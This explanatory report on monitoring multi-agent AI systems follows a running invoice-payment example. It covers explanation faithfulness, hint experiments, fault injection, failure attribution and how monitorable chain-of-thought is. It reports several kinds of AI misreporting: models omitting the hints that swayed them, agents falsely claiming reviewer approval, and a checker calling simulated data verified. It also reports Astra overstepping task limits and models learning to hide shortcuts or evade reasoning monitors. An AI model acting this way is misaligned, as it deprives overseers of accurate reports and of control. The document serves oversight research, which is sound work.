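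| Approvals, original order | Approvals, altered order | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The approval depends on the order |
| 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | There may be an effect, but chance could explain it, so more runs are needed |
| 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Changing the order alone makes little or no difference |
| 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | A's decision is unstable, and the order does not explain it |

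With 19 approvals in the unchanged runs, approvals in the altered runs would have to fall to 13 or fewer for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small samples. This comparison can therefore miss small effects. Even if A approved all 20 altered runs, its true rejection rate for such runs could be as high as 14%.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) traces an error by the model Gemma 3 27B to the names of a program's inputs. When describing a short program with two inputs named "max" and "min", the model gave the wrong range for the program's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the inputs were named "a" and "b" instead, it made the error in only 1 of 30, although the arithmetic was identical.

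In that study, an AI agent chose the changes to test. A full investigation involved 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2. At that price, the company would pay $1,000 to $2,000 a day to investigate every payment, but only $80 to $160 for the 80 on hold. Payment agents that make many tool calls could cost more to rerun.

Each edit should change only one thing. If someone lowers the order's total but not the prices of its items, the order no longer adds up, and A may reject the invoice for that reason. Deleting the order has a similar problem, because A may have an instruction to reject invoices without one. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) recommends marking a test as inconclusive if the edit is invalid or changes several factors.

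### When the decision stays the same

If A still approves the invoice with the altered order, its explanation may be false. But A may also have had other evidence that was sufficient by itself. Suppose a delivery note confirms the $900 too. The company can change each document separately and then both together. Here are the approvals out of 20 for two possible versions of A:

| Order | Delivery note | A accepts either document | A ignores the order |
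|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $900 | 19 | 19 |
| $600 | $900 | 18 | 19 |
| $900 | $600 | 18 | 3 |
| $600 | $600 | 2 | 2 |

Changing only the order has almost no effect, whether A accepts either document as sufficient or ignores the order. A wrong delivery note with a correct order distinguishes the two cases. If A accepts either document, it approves the invoice, and its explanation was incomplete but not false. If A ignores the order, it rejects the invoice, and its explanation was unfaithful. Three documents would require eight combinations, or 160 runs, so the company should save this test for important cases.

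Similar redundancy occurs in stated reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before it answers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in such text:

importance = P(same final answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer, given only the text before it)

The researchers estimated each probability by having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first time, this did not change the probability of its final answer. The second time, the model found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. On easier problems, fewer responses contained any step that mattered, because the model would probably have reached the same answer by another route.

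Other language models could not reliably tell from the text which steps were important. They did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the best achievable score. Du and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, so the results may differ for the much larger models that companies use as agents.

### Experiments with planted hints

A company rarely knows every factor that could have influenced an agent's decision. Researchers get around this by adding a known factor. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

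Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as an answer from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. Chen and colleagues then tested two newer models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where one had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

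Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, in 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model and that the judge accepted more statements as acknowledgements. The overall rate also depends heavily on the measurement method, rising from 69.7% to 82.6% under a second automated method. Comparisons within the study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

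Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it claimed that the model had given the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. An agent that keeps notes on its past decisions constantly receives hints of this second kind. If A's notes show that it approved a supplier's last ten invoices, that record may influence the eleventh approval without appearing in A's explanation.

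The models also acknowledged the hint far more often in their stated reasoning than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If A passes only its final answer to B, B may never see the real reason, even though the log contains it.

Agents get much of their information through tools, and they are less likely to disclose that a cue influenced their answer when it arrived that way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people's views differ and a cue about the user's preferences. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among answers that followed the cue, every model was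 less likely to state that it was adapting the answer when the cue came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email chain, than when they received a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. A receives supplier emails as raw text from a tool, and most of these models disclosed least under that combination. However, the experiment used matters of opinion, so disclosure rates for invoices could be quite different.

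### Predicting decisions on new cases

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict how the agent will decide similar cases. To test this, the company can show readers an invoice, A's decision and a second, similar invoice. The readers predict A's decision on the second invoice, once without the explanation of the first decision and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate the benefit as

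gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers correctly predict 80 of 100 decisions without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20, or 30%. The readers can be people or models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two features. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with gains from 11% to 37%. A perfect score was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3 32B, the gain was 36%, and the most any explanation could have achieved was 78%.

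However, an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer helped nearly as much, with a gain of 28–33% compared with 30–36% for the model's own explanation. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reading a sensible account of the case, which any capable model can apparently write, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

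The prediction test takes the most work of these tests because it requires many similar cases, each with A's actual decision and two predictions. It evaluates explanations as a group, so it can't show that A's explanation for a particular payment is true. The company could run it before introducing a new version of A.

### Using imperfect explanations to find errors

Mayne and colleagues argue that people should not discard models' explanations just because some of them are wrong. Their argument is most convincing when someone is looking for an error. Suppose a wrong payment has six log entries where the mistake could have started. Without a lead, an investigator checks 3.5 entries on average to find the mistake. If A's explanation points to the right entry 60% of the time and the investigator starts there, the average falls to 2.2 entries, more than a third fewer.

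An explanation that is wrong 40% of the time would be a poor reason to release a payment, but an investigator can still use it as a lead, because following a wrong one wastes only two minutes.

The stated reasoning can also contain warnings that the final report leaves out. In the experiment with the misleading file, agents recognised a risk at some point in 74% of the trials in which the file ran, but most of the final reports didn't mention the security problem. Du and colleagues trained a model to use the reasoning text to identify the steps that led to an answer. It was reasonably good at this for wrong answers, which are the ones an investigator is mostly interested in, but much worse for right ones.

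### When B accepts A's explanation

B's agreement with A's explanation is weak evidence if B has seen only what A wrote. Before any check, the odds that a payment is correct are 24 to 1. Suppose B judges whether the explanation is reasonable, and accepts it for 98% of correct payments and 90% of wrong ones. B's acceptance raises the odds to 24 × 0.98 / 0.90, or about 26 to 1, which raises the probability that the payment is correct from 96.0% to 96.3%.

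If B instead reads the invoice and the order directly, it might accept 95% of correct payments and 20% of wrong ones. Acceptance then raises the odds that the payment is correct to 24 × 0.95 / 0.20 = 114, a probability of 99.1%. In both cases the log would show that B approved the payment, so anyone who relies on that approval has to check what B received.

Besides the agreement bias described earlier, a persuasive explanation can also make B less critical. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that confident reasoning led judge models to overestimate an agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points, while the agent's actual success rate hardly changed.

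The wording of a tool's output can also mislead a checker. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) kept an agent's false answer the same and varied only how a tool worded its results. Verifiers accepted the false answer 90 times out of 90 when the wording obscured the results' scope, completeness or uncertainty, and never when the wording was clear. For example, a payments tool could return "no duplicates found" after searching only the current month, and both agents would then conclude that the company had never paid the invoice.

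In a further experiment, verifiers rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. When they were asked whether the evidence supported the answer, they did not reject them all, even with the facts. B's prompt should therefore ask whether the payment is correct, and B should receive the documents and the limits of any search. B should not see A's answer or explanation until it has recorded its own verdict and reason. If A approves because the order matches but B approves without having found an order, the difference is worth challenging even though they agree.

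The coordinating software should also take B's verdict only from B's own log entry. In some of the real coding sessions that Transluce studied, agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work.

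## Testing the monitoring and tracing a failure to its cause

The payments company now has a log, a challenge path, confidence limits, holds and explanation checks, but it does not yet know whether they work together. B may object to a wrong amount and the coordinator may still fail to hold the payment, or a reviewer may approve a payment that every automated check flagged. Before relying on the system, the company has to run an acceptance test that follows each error through to the reviewer's decision.

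The company deliberately inserts errors, called seeded faults, because waiting for real ones would take too long. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

### Inserting faults at each point

The test should cover every place where an error can enter or slip through:

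- False tool result: the supplier lookup returns another supplier's account number.
- Altered handoff: the amount changes after A sends its message and before B receives it.
- Missing message: A forwards a credit note that never reaches B.
- Stale approval: the invoice changes after a reviewer approves the payment and before the money moves.
- Wrong explanation: A's stated reason cites an order that A never opened.

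A small program between the agents and their tools can insert most of these faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes one that records each tool call and changes the response before it reaches the agent. The program in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) can also make a fault permanent, temporary or intermittent. An agent that repeats a lookup may recover from a false result that appears once, but not from one that appears every time. The program should record the faults it inserts where neither the agents nor the monitors can read them.

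The company should also run each task without the fault, as in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which matched faulty and fault-free runs on the same inputs across five agent systems. Without this comparison, the company might blame the fault for a difference that arose by chance. It can also use the fault-free runs to measure the false alarm rate.

Some seeded faults do no harm. *VERSE* (2026) inserted 3,868 single faults into successful agent runs and replayed them. Only 35.7% of the runs then failed. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, while truncating the agent's context caused it 0.4% of the time. The company should therefore try each fault a few times with the monitoring off, and leave it out of the count of missed faults if the payment is still correct. It should also test combinations, since two faults at once caused 81.0% of runs to fail.

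The agents can do their part of the test in a copy of the system, but the payments they produce should go into the reviewers' normal queue, because reviewers who know about a test will probably look harder than usual. The gateway has to reject every test payment, even if a reviewer approves it.

Suppose the company inserts 12 faults of each kind and gets these invented results:

| Fault | Logged | Detected | Challenged | Held | Decided correctly |
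|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tool result | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Altered handoff | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Missing message | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Stale approval | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong explanation | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 45 |

The monitoring detected 54 of the 60 faults, or 90%, but the whole system stopped only 45, or 75%. The columns show what to repair. One missing message left no trace in the log because the coordinator had not recorded that a message was due. One stale approval led to a challenge, but the gateway made the payment anyway. Reviewers wrongly approved 7 of the 52 held payments, including 3 of the 8 that came with a wrong explanation.

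### What 60 faults can prove

With only 60 faults, the measured 90% could differ considerably from the true detection rate. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate p and n faults, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%. For the 75% that the whole system stopped, it runs from about 63% to 84%.

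Catching all 60 faults would also not prove that the monitoring catches every fault. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the company could rule out only miss rates above about 5%. At that rate, 2 of the 40 wrong payments a day would still go out, at a cost of $800. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the company would need to test 299 faults without a miss, the same number as in the earlier check of released payments.

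The results for each kind of fault are even less certain. The monitoring detected all 12 altered handoffs, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. If one kind of fault would be especially expensive, the company should test more faults of that kind.

These calculations assume 60 separate faults. If the company instead creates 12 faults and runs each one five times, the five results for each fault will probably be similar. In the extreme case where they always agree, the company has only 12 independent results. Catching 11 of the 12 faults would give 55 successes in 60 runs, but the interval would run from 65% to 99%. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), a test of whether logs are good enough to diagnose failures, treats related faults as one group when computing its intervals.

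A small test also cannot show whether a change has helped. If a new version detects 57 of 60 faults instead of 54, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% would take more than 400 faults for each version. It's also unclear how long a result remains valid. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers and found only 14 that focused on validity over time, so it is safest to repeat the test whenever the company recalibrates the monitor.

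### Why seeded faults can be easier to catch

The wording of an injected error may reveal it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple program that looks only at the words in each step. The program was right on 65.7% of injected failures but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of injected failures and 54.5% of natural ones. The type of task explains part of this difference, since all the coding failures in the test were injected. But in a separate experiment on 468 other agent failures, the wording still added clues beyond the structure of the step only when the errors were injected.

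*CatchBench* (2026) recommends testing for such clues directly. The company can train a simple program to distinguish seeded payments from ordinary ones by their form, such as unusual phrasing or rounded amounts. If the program succeeds, the monitors may be detecting the same clues instead of the errors.

Testers also tend to choose faults with visible effects. In *AgentCheck*, agents passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests in which a tool failed, but only 4.8 out of 10 in which it returned bad data. *DataTrace* (2026) compared injected faults with ten real incidents in data systems. Nearly all the real incidents were logic errors that produced no error message, while the injected faults were a mix of silent and obvious ones.

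Real incidents are not always harder to diagnose than injected faults, however. In *DataTrace*, GPT-5 correctly located the cause of 70% of real incidents and 43% of injected faults, though ten real incidents are too few to establish a general difference.

The mix of faults also affects the result. The 75% in the table gives all five kinds equal weight. Suppose half of the company's past errors came from false tool results, 35% from wrong explanations and 5% from each of the others. With those weights, the system would stop only 61% of faults. The program in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* likewise bases its mix of faults on the pattern of problems in 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects.

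Replaying near-misses makes the test more realistic. A near-miss is an error that someone caught by luck, such as a payment to a closed account that the bank sent back. The company can rebuild the case from its log and run it in a copy of the system, using the original email and invoice and the same versions of the records. Testers don't have to invent the wording, and the error is as hard to notice as it was the first time.

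Somebody noticed every near-miss, so replays leave out errors that nobody has found. The random checks of released payments may find some of those. The company should also keep a few near-misses out of its repair work, because if engineers write a rule after seeing a case, catching that case again proves little about similar errors.

### Working back from a bad outcome

Suppose the rule that flagged the fraudulent payment in the earlier log had not existed yet, and the payment had gone out. Sixty days later, the supplier complains that it was not paid. Before blaming an agent, the investigator should confirm that there was a failure and that the agents' surroundings did not cause it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises. The supplier may have overlooked the money, or the bank may have sent it to the wrong place.

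The investigator next uses the log's links to rebuild the sequence. The payment followed B's approval, which B gave after reading version 7 of the supplier record. A had written that version after reading an email. The investigator then reads forwards and compares each step with the task, which was to pay the invoice to the supplier's confirmed account. The first departure comes when A changes the account based on an unconfirmed email.

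That makes A's change a possible cause, but an early mistake may not matter if an agent corrects it later. The final step is to correct the mistake and rerun the task from that point. In this case, A would leave the old account in place and refer the email to a person. As with reruns that test an explanation, the investigator needs several corrected runs and several unchanged ones.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use the same idea to define a decisive error. A step is decisive if

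original run fails, and run with only that step's mistake corrected succeeds

The steps before it stay the same, and later steps may adapt to the correction. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest.

Using another definition can shift the blame to a different agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for catching an error and missed it, they blame that agent. The decisive error is A's change to the record under the first definition, but B's approval under the second if B's job included confirming new accounts. Both answers are useful because the company may want to restrict A's changes and improve B's check. But anyone comparing error counts for the two agents needs to know which definition was used.

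*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole procedure. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, has a language model suggest what went wrong in each, edits the plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the task. On two sets of general research tasks, this turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the suggested causes and left the rest undecided.

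### When the investigator cannot name one step

An investigation can fail because the log is incomplete. Zhu and Pu tested this with simulated workflows in which one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and the error took effect several steps later. With the full log, five current models found the step where the error began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When the log contained only general fields of the kind OpenTelemetry defines, the models recognised almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They usually blamed the step where the damage became visible.

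The most important missing information was the content of the decision. Without it, no model found the origin of any failure in the main experiment. In the payments example, this would be like recording that A called the supplier tool but not which supplier it chose.

A model may name a cause even when the log doesn't contain enough evidence to identify it. Zhu and Pu created pairs of failures with different origins but identical visible logs, and told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out other origins first reduced the rate to 0% for Opus 5 and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol abstain more often when the log did contain the answer.

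In other cases the record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to find. The experts who labelled Zhang and colleagues' 184 failed runs spent 84 hours on them in total, or about 27 minutes per run. To determine whether information was missing or an agent had overlooked it, they sometimes had to visit the websites the agent had used. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

Finally, a failure may have no single decisive step. Suppose A enters both the wrong account and the wrong amount. Correcting only one still leaves a wrong payment, so reruns that change one step at a time will identify neither error as the cause. In other runs, any one of several corrections would have prevented the failure. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the 184 labelled runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of these, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own errors. In the other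 5, two agents had contributed to the same failure, for example when one told another to click a button that did not exist and the other clicked something unrelated.

The investigator can tell these situations apart by listing every cause that fits the log and testing each one, alone and then in pairs. If the log lacks the information to distinguish two causes, the company needs to log more. If one correction repairs the run, the search has succeeded. If only a pair of corrections works, or several work separately, the report should name all the steps involved. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores models on whether they find several such steps instead of one.

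### How well models find the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues published their labelled runs as a dataset called Who&When. It covers 127 multi-agent systems that failed at questions requiring research on the web or in files. At best, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once, and the decisive step 14.2% of the time, when it read one step at a time. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step.

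The prompt was part of the problem. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the instructions the human experts had followed. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy in finding the step from 6% to 24% on the longer runs.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Who&When. The models found the decisive step in 43–52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25–39% of long runs, which average 29. The long-run percentages appear to come from only 28 cases, so the top result of 39% has a 95% interval of about 24% to 58%.

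Models trained for this task can score higher on their own tests. *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% step accuracy in its main test, which did not use Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compared. Such results may not carry over to other kinds of work. The first choice of *VERSE* matched a step that people had marked as wrong in only 22.6% of 208 failed coding runs.

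The table gives the best agent and step results from each test. The rows use different runs, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Source | Test | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 other failures, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short runs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
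| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long runs | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| *ASCon* | Its own main test | 81.6% | 63.9% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the logs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Who&When also lacks this information, because its logs contain only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from those logs.

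At these accuracy levels, the company can use a model's answer to decide which step to rerun first, but not which agent to change. Totals across runs may be more useful than single answers. On the long runs in Who&When, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the model's proposal separately from the conclusion that a person signs.

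### Where errors enter long runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens between the original error and the visible failure in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the full record and filled in a 38-field form. The fields included where the error began, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and which controls could have reached it.

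Errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the Who&When runs. In 42% of all 95 runs, the error began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26% it began with an invented fact, result or input. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the error began before the step that the human experts had called decisive, often because the plan already contained a false assumption.

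In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, the agents either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false information. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief.

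Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have observed and reached each error:

| Control | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
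| Human review | 33% |

Restoring an agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

For the payments company, these results favour having B read the source documents instead of A's summary, and having a statement of the task that neither agent can rewrite. However, nobody reran the failed tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages are judgements about what might have helped. The researchers checked by hand the 11 cases in which Claude placed the error later than the human experts had, but they have not yet checked a broader sample of the forms this way. In nearly all the runs, the agents changed nothing outside their own workspace, so the study can't show how well these controls would prevent a wrong transfer.

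A text search of all 184 Who&When runs, which did not rely on Claude's judgement, showed that 26 of the 58 long runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset lists an agent other than the coordinator as the cause of failure in 21 of the 25. Accuracy scores on the long runs therefore depend partly on naming an agent as the cause when the software supplied the answer. The payments company should record crashes and blocked requests as a separate cause of failure, or it may spend weeks adjusting A's prompt to fix a fault in the software around A.

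## What the logs can and cannot show about the models' internal behaviour

If reruns trace a wrong payment to A's approval of an invoice, the company knows which step to fix but may still not know why A approved the invoice. The reason depends on what happened inside the model, and most of the log covers only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Five kinds of evidence

This table lists five kinds of evidence a company could collect about a decision, ordered from furthest from the model's own computation to closest. Activations, in the last row, are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

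| Evidence | What it can establish | What it only suggests | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | What A did and what the tools returned | Why A did it | Whoever runs the tools |
| Messages between agents | What A told B | Whether the message changed B's decision | Whoever controls the handoffs |
| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote before it answered | Which considerations produced the answer | The provider, and deployers to varying degrees |
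| Token probabilities | How expected each piece of text was | Whether the answer is correct | Deployers whose provider supplies them |
| Activations | What information someone can extract from the model's internal state | Whether the model uses that information | Whoever runs the model itself |

Evidence from closer to a model's computation is sometimes less useful. For example, the company needs the payment record to find out which account received the money, and data about activations could not replace it.

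Many companies cannot get a model's full stated reasoning. In 2025, the standard interfaces of OpenAI and Google returned a summary instead of the original text, as did Anthropic's for its Claude 4 models. A summary can omit a sentence that matters, so finding nothing suspicious in it does not show that the original contained nothing suspicious. Providers change what they return, so a company should check the documentation for the exact model it uses. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can store the full reasoning text.

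Outside testers also have limited access to models' reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see the reasoning of Astra, released in September 2026, on two days of a three-day evaluation. Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI monitors the full record, including the reasoning, when customers' Astra agents use tools. But that monitor checks for misaligned behaviour, such as an agent disabling a safeguard, so the payments company can't count on it to catch a careless approval.

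### Two processes behind one log

If A would approve anything from a supplier but still opens each order as a routine step, its log, including its stated reasoning, can be identical to the one it would produce by comparing the order with the invoice. If both processes produce this log equally often, reading it more carefully will not help to tell which one A used.

Rerunning A with an altered order can separate them. But the result depends on the supplier in the test. Here are invented approvals out of 20 runs for two versions of A:

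| Supplier | Order | A compares the documents | A approves regular suppliers out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Matches | 19 | 19 |
| Regular | Does not match | 2 | 19 |
| New | Matches | 19 | 19 |
| New | Does not match | 2 | 2 |

The habit does not apply to new suppliers, so both versions compare the documents for them. The difference shows only when a regular supplier has a mismatched order. A company that tested A with made-up suppliers, as testers often do to avoid using real data, would conclude that both versions were careful.

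Even this test shows only what the decision depends on in the cases the company tried. A version of A that compares the totals exactly and one that ignores the cents would both produce the results in the middle column. They would differ only in a case like an invoice for $900.40 with an order for $900.00. The company can rule out particular processes by designing a case where they would lead to different decisions, but it can't test every possible process.

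### Why stated reasoning is worth monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes monitoring models' stated reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Models currently reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it.

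The main argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that the model needs it for hard tasks. A standard model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them again. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work that found that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal it.

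The payments company can't rely much on this argument. A capable model can probably compare two totals without writing anything down, so whatever A writes about the comparison may not affect its decision. The argument is more relevant to a reconciliation with many entries and several currencies, where A needs to write down intermediate results.

A model's intentions do sometimes appear in the logged text. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated security exercises. In a subset of runs chosen because Astra was more likely to overstep, its reasoning always addressed what the task allowed, yet it still often exceeded those limits. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had a warning.

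But the same runs show that such text can be hard to interpret. Astra also often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly concluded that it was. If Astra overstepped only because it had worked out that nothing was real, the runs are weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real company. Even with the raw reasoning, the institute could not yet tell how much this had influenced Astra's actions, and it was running further experiments to find out.

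### Why the text may stop being informative

One problem is that a model can leave out a factor that changed its answer, as the planted-hint experiments described earlier show. This is especially likely when the factor is a habit, because the model may not need to write anything to follow it.

Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* warns that changes to the rewards used in training could leave developers unable to read a model's reasoning, which is now mostly in plain language.

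A third possibility is that models will do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read. In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of words. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through some of its layers repeatedly to allow more computation before the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

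Messages between agents can drift in the same way. Reid and colleagues list communication that people can no longer read among the failures of multi-agent systems, and they caution that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last. The payments company can limit this drift in messages by making A and B use fixed forms for handoffs, but it can't control the reasoning text this way.

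*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two measures to detect these changes early. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. "The invoice matches, so approve" is legible but has poor coverage, because it gives neither total. Any capable model can rate both with a published prompt, so a company with access to the full text could track them from one model version to the next. But an invented comparison of the two totals would still score well on both measures.

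### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour. OpenAI measures it with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. The model performs a task, and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
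- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = share of positive cases the monitor detects × share of negative cases it correctly clears

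A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

OpenAI repeated the tests with three monitors. One was given the task and the stated reasoning, another was given the task and the actions, and the third was given everything. The monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than the one without it, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

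The order changed in a separate test, where OpenAI instructed the model to carry out sabotage and hide it. Monitors that could see the model's actions did much better than the one that saw only its reasoning. The payments company should therefore give its monitor both. Reasoning helps to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate act, while actions are more reliable evidence when a model may be tailoring its reasoning to the monitor.

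### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. Models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning when testers instruct them to.

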